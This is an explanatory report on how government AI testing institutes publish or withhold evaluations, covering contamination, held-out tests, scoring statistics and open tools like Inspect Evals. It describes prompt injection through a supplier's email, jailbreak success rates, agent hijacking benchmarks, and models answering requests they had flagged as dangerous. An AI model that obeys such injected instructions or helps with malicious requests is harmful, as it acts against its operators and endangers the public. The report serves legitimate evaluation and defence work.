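# Published government AI evaluations and held-out tests: what each does for trustworthy results

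## What an AI evaluation consists of

Several governments now run institutes that test artificial intelligence models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. An institute that has built a good test must choose between publishing it, so that AI companies, universities and other governments can run it on their own models, and keeping it private, so that nobody can prepare a model for the questions and high scores remain meaningful. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay by staff at Britain's AI Security Institute on their first year of testing the most capable models, describes this difficulty. They still had to settle with companies how much to share so that others could trust the results "without revealing our full testing methodology".

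The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though a model assessment listed there still uses the old name. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that was formed in November 2024 and works on shared testing methods.

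### One test from start to finish

An evaluation is a procedure for giving an AI model tasks, scoring its responses and reporting the result. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, meant for comparing models. An item is one question or task in the benchmark, with its answer or scoring rule. Some bodies, including the International Network, say "evaluation" where others say "benchmark".

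Suppose an institute wants to know whether models are any use to people who bake bread at home. That is too vague to test, so the institute narrows it to one ability, working out from a written description why a loaf failed. The Network's guide for independent testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, has a term for the thing a test is meant to capture, the "measurement construct". The Network wants testers to define it, and to admit what it leaves out, before they run anything. With the construct settled, bakers write 400 items for the institute. One of them reads:

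> A loaf rose well in the oven but sank in the middle as it cooled. Give two likely causes, and say how the baker could tell which one was to blame.

An evaluation framework, which is software for running evaluations, sends the question to the model and saves the reply. Someone must first choose the settings, including the wording of the instructions, how much the model reasons before answering, and whether the developer's safeguards are on or off. The hosting company can also matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

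The next step is scoring. If the item were multiple choice, a program could compare the model's letter with the right one. In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) experience, open questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do, but they are harder to mark. The bakers therefore write a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain. Theirs gives one point for naming underbaking, one for dough that rose too long, and one for a workable check, such as cutting the loaf open to look for a gummy centre. A reply needs all three points to pass. Marking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so institutes often use a second language model as a judge to apply the rubric. AISI calibrates its automatic judges against scores from human experts, and the Network tells testers to do the same on a representative sample.

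A model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so testers often give it each item several times. If the model passes the sunken-loaf item on two of five attempts, it scores 0.4 under averaging, 0 under a majority rule, and 1 under a rule that counts an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. The average or the majority suits someone who wants a dependable kitchen assistant, while the any-success rule suits someone worried about a user who can keep asking until an attempt works.

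Before the official run, the institute's staff try different prompts and settings to get the model's best performance, which testers call capability elicitation. If they adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report, the score will overstate the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and most consequential errors in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of items for first experiments and 70 to 80% for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final run. For the bread test, that could mean 5, 295 and 100 items.

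The model gets one attempt at each of those last 100 and passes 70, for a score of 70%. That score needs a margin of error. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. A rival model's score of 75% would fall well inside that range, so the test gives only weak grounds for calling the rival better.

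NIST statisticians distinguish "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on a fixed set of items, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The 61-to-79 range concerns generalized accuracy, because it treats the 100 items as a sample of all the failed-loaf questions a baker might have written. For the 100 items alone, the only uncertainty comes from the model's variation between attempts, and more attempts will reduce that uncertainty. Generalized accuracy is usually what people care about. *Validity*, a teaching chapter on measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that people report a benchmark number because they expect it to generalise. Most of the trouble with published tests comes from the gap between the two kinds of accuracy.

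### The parts an institute can publish or keep

The finished bread test has seven parts, and the institute can decide about each one separately.

| Part | In the bread test | What publication gives to others |
|---|---|---|
| Framework software | The program that sends questions, calls the judge and saves records | A way to run tests, including tests of their own |
| Items | The 400 questions | The means to run this test, or to train a model on it |
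| Answers | The bakers' correct diagnoses | The means to mark replies without the institute's help |
| Scoring rules | The three marking points, the pass mark, the rule for combining attempts | Knowledge of exactly what earns credit |
| Transcripts | The full record of what the model read, wrote and did | The reasons behind each score, and usually the items too |
| Results | 70%, with a range of 61% to 79% | A comparison between models |
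| Account of what is measured | The definition of the skill, with evidence that the score tracks it | Grounds for judging whether the score means what the institute claims |

Software is the easiest part to release on its own. A framework such as UK AISI's Inspect runs whatever items its user supplies, so the institute can release it without exposing any private questions. Evaluators can also release questions and answers separately, and the Network counts withholding either as a way to lower the risk that models have trained on the test. However, withholding an answer gives little protection if people can easily work it out, as any competent baker could for the sunken-loaf item.

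Transcripts are often the only way to see how a model got its score. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, gave the example of flight booking. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may record a success and miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The Network therefore advises testers to keep complete records of the tested model and of the judge, along with the model version, the provider and every setting. But a complete record of the model's session includes the question, and the judge's record normally includes the rubric, so an institute that publishes both records in full also publishes those test items.

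Results, by contrast, can be published without the other parts of an evaluation. In its road map for a new programme, AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that names each model, dataset, task and metric and gives the scores with their uncertainty, but NIST will keep the data.

A useful way to sort these parts comes from Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, who divide a benchmark into content and design. Test content is the material of the test: the questions, the answers, the rule for deciding whether a reply matches, and the procedure for turning item scores into one number. Test design is the account of what the test measures and the evidence that the score measures it. The SAT, the American college admissions exam, already works along this line. Its owner, the College Board, guards the live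 questions and publishes the specifications and the studies of how well scores predict college grades. (Truong and colleagues want AI benchmarks to follow suit, with private content and public design.)

The line between design and content is less clear for scoring. They define content to include the rule for marking a reply, but they also list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design should include. The bread test suggests how both can be right. The institute could announce that a reply must name the causes of a fault and give a way to check them, because that criterion is general and helps readers interpret the score. The three marking points for the sunken loaf belong to content because they amount to the answer.

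Framework software, transcripts and results fall outside the division altogether. The software can be empty of content, and transcripts are full of it.

### What exposure does to a score

Suppose the institute posts all 400 bread items on its website. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so the items may unintentionally end up in the next model's training data. That model may then recall the answer about the sunken loaf without being any better at diagnosing loaves. This is contamination, a model's exposure to test items or answers that raises its score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. It can also happen during the test, if a model with web access looks up the answers. CAISI researchers at NIST use the term "solution contamination" when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. In either case, benchmark accuracy rises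 while generalized accuracy stays the same, and a reader who sees only the 70% cannot tell that this has happened.

A developer can also benefit from a published test without copying any of its items. It can train its model on failed-loaf problems in the same three-part format until the score rises, whether or not the model's baking advice improves in general. This is teaching to the test, much as in schools. It is harder to condemn than contamination because some of the training may produce real skill.

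Scores on a fixed test also rise because models get better at the task. When all the leading models pass 97 or 98 of the 100 bread items, the test can no longer separate them, which is called saturation. Keeping the items secret does not prevent this, because the models can answer them without having seen them before.

The usual defence against contamination and teaching to the test is a held-out test, whose items the tester keeps from the developers of the models it measures. NIST also uses the term "sequestered" and calls the material "blind data". The institute did something similar on a small scale when it left 100 items untouched until the final run, but that guards the score only against the institute's own tinkering, whereas a held-out test also guards it against the company's.

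A test is hard to keep completely secret when the model runs on the company's computers, because the institute has to send each question in full through the company's interface. Truong and colleagues point out that every such call is an opportunity for someone to log the question. An unpublished test that a few outside parties may have seen, in this way or another, is called semi-private.

### Two uses of a score

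How much each part of an evaluation matters depends on who wants the score and why. A developer may want to find faults in its own model. If the model fails 30 bread items, the developer will want to read those 30 replies beside the rubric, and may discover that the model nearly always names the causes but fails to suggest a check, which its engineers can fix. For this purpose, the items, scoring rules and transcripts are far more useful than the score. A ready-made test is most useful to a follower developer, one whose models trail the most capable ones. Such a company often has fewer staff for safety testing and may have nobody to write 400 good questions.

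An outsider wants the score for a different reason, to check a developer's claims. If a company announces that its model diagnoses loaves as well as a professional baker, a retailer or a ministry would like to know whether that is true before relying on it. The AI Security Institute argues that independent testers have a legitimacy that companies lack, because they have no stake in the outcome and can choose which risks to examine. In its view, though, the science was still too young for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe. The outsider needs some assurance that the developer had not seen the questions, and enough of the test design to judge what the score is evidence of, but does not need the questions themselves.

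Government bodies try to serve both groups. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on its draft guidance on benchmark testing and named developers, companies that deploy AI and third-party evaluators as the main audience. In the AI Technology Evaluation road map, NIST promises developers a measure of how their models perform and also presents itself as a neutral third party.

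The two uses conflict when they rely on the same questions. A developer that goes through the bread questions, finds the missing checks and trains its model to supply them is using a published test as intended. If the model then passes 95 of the 100, the company has good reason to be pleased, but a ministry that wants to know how the model handles descriptions of loaves it hasn't seen before will need new questions.

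## What government institutes publish and what they keep private

Government institutes have mostly responded to this conflict by publishing software, guidance and other people's questions, while keeping private the questions they wrote for their own most serious tests. The division is not always clear-cut, and the institutes do not all give the same reason for it.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI stated its position in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), three months after its launch. It kept details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It planned to publish only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information.

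The same document reports some early tests, in more or less detail depending on the subject. For a test of bias in career advice, AISI explained most of the procedure. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and hobbies, varied the sex or the parents' occupations, and compared the careers that a model recommended. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. Another researcher could build a similar test from that description. On microbiology, AISI reported only that it had compared models on 101 questions and that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

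Taken literally, "methodology" covers both the design and the content of tests, and a reader who knows neither has little basis for interpreting a score. AISI soon became more open. In May 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests of leading models, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use and adapt it. Ministers wanted start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments to run their own tests with it, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

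Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests, followed in November 2024. AISI built it with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire described it as a repository of "community contributed" benchmarks, including most of those that leading developers commonly report. It began with dozens of tests and now has more than 200.

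Contributors to UK AISI's catalogue, *Inspect Evals*, usually write the code that runs an existing benchmark in Inspect. The questions come from whoever made the benchmark, so AISI can host the code for such a test without controlling its questions. The catalogue includes a Thai school exam, software faults from 12 popular Python projects, and ten tasks from Google DeepMind on whether an AI agent could spread by itself, for example by opening an email account and installing a model. One entry, a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, has a note that the data was taken down after a copyright notice from the company The Art of Problem Solving.

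None of the catalogue's descriptions identifies an entry as one of AISI's own high-stakes tests, which measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. AISI has not explicitly said that it excludes those tests, but it describes the collection as covering open benchmarks, and its 2024 policy makes exclusion the most likely explanation. The catalogue does include public datasets on dangerous subjects. One has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and another has 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety.

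AISI's most recent large release is the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working practices that a testing team needs around Inspect. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute sorts these into five layers:

- Evaluate is the framework for writing and running tests.
- Isolate covers the sealed environments in which a model can run untrusted code without affecting anything else.
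- Connect sits between researchers and the companies that host models, and lets an organisation audit its calls and control their cost.
- Run is the researcher's workspace, with its machines and data.
- Scale deals with hosting the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

AISI wants other organisations to be able to set up serious testing without starting from nothing, and several already use parts of its system. The release is partial, since AISI opened its methods and infrastructure "where we can" and linked to code where open code exists. Test questions are not one of the system's layers. Much of AISI's working method is now public, so the 2024 statement fits its practice best if "methodology" means the particular tests it runs on new models.

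### The United States

Much of the American guidance is still in draft, including NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guide to automated benchmark testing. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and it draws on CAISI's experience of testing leading models with American AI organisations. NIST suggests that such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

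NIST has also published NIST AI 800-3, the statistical guidance that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST demonstrated its techniques on 22 leading models and three widely used benchmarks, so it did not need private questions. A further draft, NIST AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests for their own purposes, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Dioptra, free software that NIST released in July 2024, helps developers measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

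The newest draft extends public guidance to tests of uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do. Governments have most reason to keep the contents of these tests private. CAISI asked for comments on the draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026, and comments close on 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST is adopting under an executive order of 29 September. In 2024, UK AISI listed uplift studies as its way of finding out how much a model helps a bad actor compared with existing tools such as internet search.

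CAISI is less open with the tests it has built itself. In September 2025 it assessed three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a public benchmark, but readers have to trust CAISI's scores on the private ones. NIST did not explain in the announcement why CAISI kept them private.

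A later test came with an explanation for keeping its data private. In late October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing infrastructure, announced DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. The government chose the subject, and experts selected the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tried DualChem on about 30 leading models, which were generally 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Models often answered questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company held out the data because models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning that they fit the particular questions too closely.

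The announcement gives outsiders a useful finding about safeguards without letting them train models on the questions. Scale's staff also worked on the questions, which shows that people outside the government may know what is in a "government" test.

Government evaluation results have become scarcer. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026 reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released reports on how safely particular systems performed. The White House did not respond to the reporter's specific questions about the center, which has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Draft guidance has continued to appear, so the change mainly affects results. Test contamination is a poor explanation for the change, because a score alone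 gives a developer almost nothing to train on.

### Tests on data that stays with NIST

Another part of NIST runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the clearest American example of a held-out test. It started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. In the first tasks, models interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

NIST is recruiting data providers and model providers. A data provider supplies an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how well top models do that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. The programme will grow in four phases, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. It has set no dates for the phases, which depend on its capacity and the number of participants.

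NIST says it sequesters the data to remove the risk that a developer has trained on it, and to allow the use of data whose public distribution would be undesirable. A hospital, for instance, might want to know which model reads its scans best without posting them online. On its question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for unclassified material that agencies must still safeguard.

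Holding out AITE's images keeps developers from preparing for them, but its three image tasks are a small sample of what a model might do. NIST warns that with so few datasets, people should not expect a model's performance on AITE to carry over to new data and tasks.

NIST presents AITE as the latest in a portfolio of evaluations that its Information Technology Laboratory manages. The best-known of the older ones is the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST has run continuously since 2017 and renamed the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation in 2023. Companies submit their face-matching software in compiled form, which NIST can run but cannot easily read. NIST tests the software on its own computers with photographs it does not share with the companies, including visa pictures and police mugshots. It then publishes the error rates of each named product.

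A company entering the face test can read the test plan beforehand to learn what the software has to do, roughly what kinds of photograph to expect and how NIST will count mistakes. NIST publishes most of the design but keeps the photographs private. Publishing them would let companies tune their products to those particular faces. It would also expose the people in the photographs, many of whom had their picture taken by the police or at a border and never agreed to its use in testing.

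AITE applies the same arrangement to newer models. A face-matching program is small enough to hand over, but the developer of a leading language model may refuse to let the model leave its own computers.

### International guidance and other countries

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice guide for independent testers who want to use existing evaluations. The Network recommends surveying public benchmarks first, and notes that the testing software Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot come with many installed. On contamination, it warns that even training on a benchmark's format may give a model a higher score than it would get on unseen data.

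Two other pieces of the Network's advice are easier to follow with a public benchmark than with a private test. The Network wants testers to inspect the items by hand where possible, to see whether they measure what their makers claim. It also favours benchmarks on which other people have already reported results, because a tester can then check a new score against the old ones. A tester using someone else's held-out test may be unable to do either.

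To stop models from looking up answers during a test, the Network recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, and using another language model to scan transcripts for cheating.

The guide covers automated tests of what models can do, which UK AISI described in 2024 as broad but shallow. It leaves out human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test. The shared guidance therefore gives the least help with institutes' most sensitive work, although the American draft on uplift may help fill the gap.

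Public information about practice elsewhere is incomplete. Singapore publishes Moonshot and a *Starter Kit* for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on language models. In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity (that the results hold outside the test). Reproducibility is difficult to demonstrate if nobody else may see the test items, but a company could show them to a regulator or an independent tester without publishing them. Comparable public statements from the Japanese and Korean institutes, which also belong to the Network, are hard to find.

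| Body or programme | Public | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Inspect, Inspect Evals, the Engineering Playbook and selected results | Details of its own tests, and some results | Manipulation, for the tests; proprietary, sensitive or national security information, for the results |
| CAISI | Draft guidance on benchmarks and uplift; earlier model assessments | Benchmarks built with universities and agencies; recent assessments | None in the DeepSeek announcement, and none for the recent silence |
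| DualChem (Scale AI and CAISI) | A description, and scores for about 30 models | The test data | Models overfit to widely distributed tests |
| NIST's AITE | Task descriptions, metrics and named models' scores | Test data | Contamination, and data unsuited to public distribution |
| International Network | Guidance for independent testers | The guide contains no test set | Advises that private questions or answers lower contamination risk |
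| Singapore | Moonshot and the *Starter Kit* | No documented policy found | None found |

### Protecting the score and protecting the public

The reasons in the right-hand column are mostly of two kinds. An institute may keep a test private because contamination or teaching to the test would make its scores less reliable, or because the material could help someone cause harm. Officials often mention the two reasons together, but they call for different rules about who may see a test and for how long.

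To protect a score, an institute has to keep its test questions from the developers whose models it will test, and off any website where those developers might gather training data. It could still show the questions to an academic auditor or another government that promised to keep them confidential. When the material is dangerous, the institute has to keep it from members of the public who might act on it, whether or not they have anything to do with AI. The developer may be one of the safer parties to tell, since it can use a troubling question to repair its model's safeguards.

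The institute needs to keep the bread test private only while using it. Once it retires the test, it can publish the 400 questions with little risk, except any it plans to reuse, so that other people can examine the old scores. But a test that contains instructions for making a poison is just as dangerous to publish after it is retired.

The consequences of a leak also differ. If the bread questions get out, the institute can replace them, which costs money but restores the test. Replacing leaked chemistry questions would also restore the test, but any dangerous instructions that got out would still be in circulation. An institute might reasonably accept a small risk of leaking the bread questions but refuse the same risk for the chemistry questions.

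The most dangerous part of a test may also differ from the part a developer would most like to see. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research on DualChem, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process that can produce good or bad materials. Thousands of students might ask something similar. The hazard is more likely to be in the rubric, or in the transcript of a model that answers well. An institute worried only about public safety could publish many of its questions and keep the rubrics and transcripts private. That would do little to keep the score trustworthy, since a developer could hire chemists to write the answers.

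Some tests need only one kind of protection. AITE's quantum science images are unlikely to hurt anybody, but their value as a test depends on developers not having trained on them. The 3,668 questions in Inspect Evals are designed to limit misuse instead. They are proxy questions, which test knowledge that tends to go along with a dangerous skill. If they are chosen carefully, they can be published without teaching the skill itself, but they can still end up in training data.

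The two reasons can conflict. Suppose a chemistry test shows that a model answers 40 questions it should refuse. Public safety is a good reason to give the developer those questions immediately, so that it can fix the fault. But as with the bread test, the institute would then need new questions to check whether the fix worked.

AISI's restriction on proprietary information falls outside both categories. It protects the company whose model the institute has tested, sometimes before release, so it applies mainly to results and transcripts. The company can waive it, and some of the information will lose its commercial value once the model is on sale.

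Institutes seldom explain why they withhold a particular piece of material, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what they could safely release. For example, AISI's 2024 statement doesn't make clear whether it withheld its 101 microbiology questions to protect its scores or because a good set of answers could help someone grow something dangerous. The first reason is weaker than it was, since the results AISI reported end in 2023 and it has had ample time to write replacements, but the age of the test doesn't affect the second.

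## What published evaluations give developers behind the frontier

A hypothetical twelve-person company sells an ordering assistant to small bakeries. Its engineers downloaded a free open-weight model, trained it further on invoices and supplier emails, and hope to release it next month. Nobody there has run a safety test before. Because the assistant reads email and places orders, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an email to order forty extra sacks of rye, and the assistant might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

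A company that builds on an open-weight model can't rely on the original model's safety scores. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist for people who document such models, with a warning that safety properties do not automatically carry over to versions that others build from them. A little extra training can weaken the original safeguards, so the company has to test its own version.

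### From installation to a second test

Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made tests that runs on UK AISI's Inspect software. Engineers can install it with one command and start a test with another. The installation page, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), recommends about 100 GB of free disk space. Most tests run in 0.5 GB of memory, though a few need up to 32 GB. Inspect can call models hosted on the company's own machines or by a commercial provider.

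Without Inspect, engineers at a bakery software firm would have to write their own framework, including the parts that contain the agent and recover from errors. That would probably take them at least as long as it would take Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in testing AI models. Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and UK AISI quotes it as saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves".

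The engineers find AgentDojo in UK AISI's catalogue. It measures how often outsiders can hijack an agent through the text it reads, in settings such as an office workspace or a travel booking app. They also choose AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will help with fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and a set of 250 harmless prompts that a model should answer, with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

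Writing equivalent tests would take far longer, and even adapting an existing one is slow. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they organise volunteers to add published benchmarks to the library. The volunteers work to a five-week timetable and begin with a written plan, which a manager and another volunteer review. Someone else has already designed the test and written its questions before they start.

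Before paying for a full run, the company should try a few items, check that the records look right and compare the scores with published ones, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. If the engineers run a well-known model and get a very different score from everyone else, they have probably set something up wrongly. With a test of their own, they would have no such check, and could mistake a faulty installation for a faulty model. (The Network's guide leaves out tests of agents, so it doesn't deal with the particular problems of AgentDojo.)

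Abbas and colleagues use the same check when they add a benchmark, looking for a match within 5% of the original results. Their results often fall outside that range because researchers tend not to publish the exact settings they used. Contributors who can't afford to run a whole benchmark often stop after spending $100 or running 10 to 20% of the questions, so they can easily miss a rare but important fault.

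Repeated attempts make an evaluation more expensive, and Abbas and colleagues have a rule for when to stop. They give a model 100 items ten times each, then calculate the variance between attempts at the same item, averaged across items, and the variance between the items' average scores. The first variance divided by *K*, the number of attempts per item, should be much smaller than the second. If the variances are 0.10 and 0.12, one attempt per item is too few. With five attempts, the first variance divided by *K* is 0.02, and further attempts would add little.

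Suppose 30 of 100 AgentDojo attacks succeed against the bakery assistant. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a success rate of 2%, so the company can tell that its own result is bad. From the transcripts, its engineers learn that the assistant treats anything in an invoice footer as an order from its owner. They retrain it to ignore such text and run the same attacks again, and 20 succeed.

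Whether the engineers can tell that the fix worked depends on how they calculate the standard error. If they treat the two runs as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 6.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement then runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the change could be luck. But both runs used the same attacks, so the engineers can compare the results attack by attack. If the new version blocks 12 attacks that used to succeed and falls for 2 that used to fail, the standard error is the standard deviation of the attack-by-attack differences divided by √100, or about 3.6 points, and the interval runs from roughly 3 to 17 points. This second method, which Abbas and colleagues recommend, gives the company reason to think the retraining helped.

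A company can always do this with two versions of its own model. To do it with a competitor's model, it needs either the model's result on each item, not just a published average, or both the items and access to the model.

The engineers then run the harmless prompts to check whether the assistant has started refusing ordinary requests. The second round takes some computing and a day or two of work. As with the bread test, they would be wise to set some items aside for a final check.

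### The evidence of use

The bakery company is invented, and it is hard to find a real one of its size that has documented the same steps. Most of the evidence is about the library itself and the specialists who use it.

Inspect Evals had more than 70 tests when Abbas and colleagues wrote about it in 2025 and more than 90 that September, and it has roughly doubled since. UK AISI says more than 240 people have contributed to the Inspect framework. *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a contributor's Manifund grant report, lists 28 accepted changes to Inspect and 25 to Inspect Evals over seven months. Many people build the tools, but these figures don't measure how many small developers run them.

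In a September 2025 funding request, Arcadia Impact, which was then maintaining the library under contract to UK AISI, named UK AISI, CAISI, RAND and METR (a non-profit that tests leading models) as users. It included every supporting statement it had received from users. Five came from UK AISI staff and the rest from people who had contributed code, with none from a small company that had tested its own model. One of the UK AISI staff wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the public version.

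Arcadia Impact had also asked users what was wrong with the library, and six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI replied in detail. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because someone had configured the model's tools badly. Users didn't trust the code enough to skip their own checks, so several teams were repeating the same work. These faults matter more for the bakery company than for the institutes, because the company has nobody who would notice a wrong score. Abbas and colleagues similarly note that one mistake in a popular repository's code can spread to everyone's results.

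Maintenance is also expensive. Arcadia put the cost of three months' work by the equivalent of about three full-time staff at £90,000. UK AISI's contract covered £53,000, and Arcadia asked private donors for the rest. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, has since taken over the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other users can report faults and upload their records of them. Small developers get this maintenance free, but it depends on somebody continuing to fund it.

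Among developers' own documents, xAI's are the most useful, because the company has run the same public tests on several models. xAI states in its Grok 4 card that it ran Cybench with UK AISI's Inspect. The company is an awkward example of a developer behind the frontier, because it has far more money than the bakery company and claimed state-of-the-art results for Grok 4. But in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI reasons as a developer behind the frontier would. It argues that the newer model adds little cyber risk because its Cybench score does not exceed the current frontier.

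The figures below come from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Lower is better in both results columns.

| Model | Date of card | Harmful tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | Successful hijackings (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 17% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1, with extended reasoning | November 2025 | 14% | 5% |
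| Grok 4.1, without it | November 2025 | 4% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 30% | 33% |

The Grok 4 card comes closest to the bakery company's sequence of test, fix and second test. xAI had found that earlier Grok models would help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack. It added a refusal policy to the model's standing instructions, and reports that Grok 4 then accepted fewer harmful tasks in AgentHarm and resisted the hijackings in AgentDojo. But xAI gives only one figure for each test, so readers can't tell how much the results improved.

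### Testing at all, testing better, and comparing

Published tests could help a developer in three ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Published evaluations might lead a company to run tests that it would otherwise have skipped. For the bakery company, this is the most important benefit, but it has the least evidence behind it. The case for it rests partly on the possibility that nobody else will test a little-known company's model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scores each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gives on bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar subjects. Outsiders averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77, but the outsiders mostly tested popular models.

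Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at developers, and their answers suggest that free tests would help some companies more than others. Some lacked staff or good methods, and one wanted a high-quality framework and automated tools. Inspect and its library could help with that. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A free test does little for a company that has none of these reasons to run it. Poor reporting also occurs at the frontier. Anthropic averaged 0.51 for detail, about half the 1.0 averaged by Cohere, a smaller developer, while Mistral averaged 0.32.

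There is better evidence that public tools improve testing that would have happened anyway. Apollo Research replaced its existing framework with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that moving its tests into its partners' software had been painful, and that Apollo hoped the whole field would settle on Inspect. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. For Grok 4.20, xAI built an auditing tool from Petri, an open framework by Anthropic that UK AISI lists among Inspect's extensions, and wrote its own starting scenarios. This let xAI use a competitor's method without revealing its questions or waiting for anyone else's.

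The easiest benefit to demonstrate is that a developer behind the frontier, and its customers, can compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. The AI safety group Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers on public benchmarks. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarises the group's report for the third quarter of 2025, reports that 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 jailbreaking methods, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout.

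The same public tests let outsiders follow one company over time, as in the table above. xAI wrote in April 2026 that it did not consider Grok 4.20 significantly riskier than earlier generations, but Grok 4.20's reported hijacking rate on AgentDojo was 33%, compared with 2% for Grok 4. Some of the difference may come from how xAI ran the tests. xAI also renamed its AgentHarm measure from "answer rate" to "violation rate" without explaining whether the scoring had changed. Even so, readers who have both model cards can ask xAI about the increase.

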